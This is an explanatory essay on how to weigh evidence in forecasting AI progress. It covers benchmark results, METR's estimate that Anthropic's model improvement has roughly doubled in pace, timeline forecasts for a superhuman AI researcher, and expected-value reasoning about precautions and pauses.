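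The Fable score calls for some caution because the developer reported it and ran the model at high effort. But Anthropic also reported scores of about 21% for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even without the Fable result, models from two companies scored eight times the 2025 record.

How far the result should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected. Suppose someone in October 2025 gave a 10% probability to the claim that agents would do most remote freelance work by 2029. Suppose they also thought the best score had a 40% chance of passing 40% by the following November if the claim was true, and a 4% chance if it was false. Passing 40% would then be 10 times as likely if the claim was true, so seeing it happen should raise their forecast to 53%. A forecaster who thought such a score nearly certain either way would have almost no reason to change their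 forecast.

The index measures whether the results are good enough, so it tests a claim about capability. It does not show which improvement in the models was responsible or whether agents cost less than people.

### The estimate behind the November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project based its largest recent forecast change on a different kind of evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will exist, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They all now expect this in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

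Their biggest source was METR's report on Anthropic, in which METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into an index called AECI. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

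Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave rates between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration could come from the same kind of error that made training look so effective in the reasoning papers.

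The comparison is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on well-specified tasks. The forecast also depends on AI being the cause of the faster progress. Testing that directly would require estimating how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, for example by having some randomly chosen teams work without the newest models for a few months. METR had no such control group.

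METR instead looked for other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the report had several plausible interpretations, so that evidence is apparently not conclusive either.

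Lifland and colleagues work out that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. A simple formula gives about the same number:

pace due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (total pace − 1)

With METR's main estimates, this is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The result is sensitive to both inputs:

| Total pace | AI's share of the acceleration | Pace due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
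| 1.4, with other companies' models included | 80% | 1.32 |
| 1.1, the lowest estimate | 80% | 1.08 |
| 2.9, the highest estimate | 80% | 2.52 |

One of the project's methods takes its existing model of AI progress and keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimates. With a pace of 1.7, the middle date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. This method treats the estimate as true, but the forecasters know only that METR published it, just as the listener in the coin example knows only that somebody reported three heads.

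In August, the chance of a pace of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. With a prior of 4%, evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 24 to raise the probability to 50%. If METR had an 80% chance of estimating a pace that high when the true pace was that high, and a 10% chance when it wasn't, the ratio would be 8 and the probability would be 25%.

However, the prior may be less reliable than the report. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 50% chance that the model was wrong about this, and would have given the claim a 30% chance without the model. The prior would then be 17%, and the same evidence would raise it to about 62%. Lifland and colleagues discuss why the result was unexpected under their model, but they say the analysis is highly preliminary.

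They also use simpler methods:

| Method | Main input | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of progress | The recent, faster trend | July or September 2027 |
| Extending speedups that people report for themselves | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that AI does | Anthropic's own graph | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup gained per index point | Self-reports and index scores | July or December 2027 |
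| Filtered model | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence, most of it from or about Anthropic. If the company's experience is unusual or its figures are wrong, several methods will be wrong together. Still, not every date depends on the 80% guess. Extending the recent pace gives 2027 even without further acceleration from AI.

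METR's report is therefore a good reason to expect superhuman AI researchers earlier than one did in August. It gives much weaker support to the figure of 1.7 and to forecasts that treat that figure as settled.

### Developers, trends and insiders

Forecasters who disagree about this update often disagree about which sources to trust.

Some people heavily discount developers' claims. A company raising money has reasons to announce a breakthrough whether or not it has one, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The corrected results for Sakana's kernels and for several training methods support this view. The same caution applies to employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering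 such questions. The LessWrong user wunan cites a METR study in which people tended to overestimate how much AI sped up their work.

But companies sometimes have reasons to understate, which a fixed discount ignores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. A reader who discounted the public statement would have moved further from the company's real view.

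Other forecasters prefer trends to single results. A trend combines results from many models measured in the same way, so one lucky run or hand-picked video has little effect on it. A forecaster who extrapolated METR's trend in the length of tasks AI agents can complete would have done much better than one who judged agents by their failures in 2024.

Trends have weaknesses too. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that nobody knows what task length would correspond to automating a programmer's job. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards, which can produce vastly different dates. Trends also depend on good measurements, and in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to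 measure.

A third view gives more weight to people inside the companies, because they can use models that the public can't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that public models alone could support the argument that progress jumped with Mythos but otherwise kept its old pace, but that the argument is untenable once internal models are included. Mowshowitz also argues that METR's findings should not have surprised people as much as they did, because insiders had been saying loudly for some time that progress was speeding up.

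Testimony is the strongest evidence when the speaker would have been unlikely to give it if it were false, so a team's finding is more convincing when the team did not expect it. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had publicly forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Self-reports from staff are weaker evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate how much faster researchers would have to be working. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers' work is only one input to better algorithms, alongside computing for experiments, so in a simple model the researchers' own speedup would have to be the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra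 raises this to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

The match is modest evidence, because Cotra's range is wide and the staff may be overestimating. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer researchers' speedup from the amount of code Anthropic produces, but more code does not necessarily mean proportionally more research, and Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

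The three approaches suit different claims. Heavy discounting works well for a company's claim that its product beats a rival. Trends are better for judging the field's progress. Insiders are most useful on matters outsiders cannot observe, especially when someone independent has checked their records.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

A person can think a claim is probably false and still have good reason to prepare for it. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, it pays on average when

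probability × 50 > 1

which means whenever the probability is above 2%. The claim that fell from 10% to 3% because its comparison was missing is still above this threshold. Its developer has not earned anyone's belief, but the precaution is worth taking.

The threshold depends on how well the precaution works and what it costs. If it would prevent the loss only half the time, the probability has to exceed 4%. If it would always prevent the loss but costs 10 units instead of 1, the threshold is 20%. When a test is cheap and quick, it may be better to run it first, as long as the results would arrive before the harm.

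Anthropic's safety policy requires less certainty than a forecast would. As Cotra describes it, one of the policy's thresholds applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the doubling is "plausibly attributable" to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had said it might do so very soon.

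Lifland and colleagues go further and call for companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced models. Someone could doubt their dates and still agree, if a pause seems to do little harm compared with the possible loss, or accept the dates and disagree, because a pause would delay useful technology and might be hard to enforce. To settle that argument, people would have to compare the possible harms of pausing and not pausing, as well as their probabilities.

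The checks are still necessary when thresholds are low. Suppose a government hears 25 separate warnings and takes a precaution against each, at a cost of 1 unit per precaution. If each warning has a 3% chance of being right, and each precaution would prevent a loss of 50 units if it is, the precautions save 37.5 units on average and cost 25. If the chance is only 1%, they save 12.5 units on average for the same cost.
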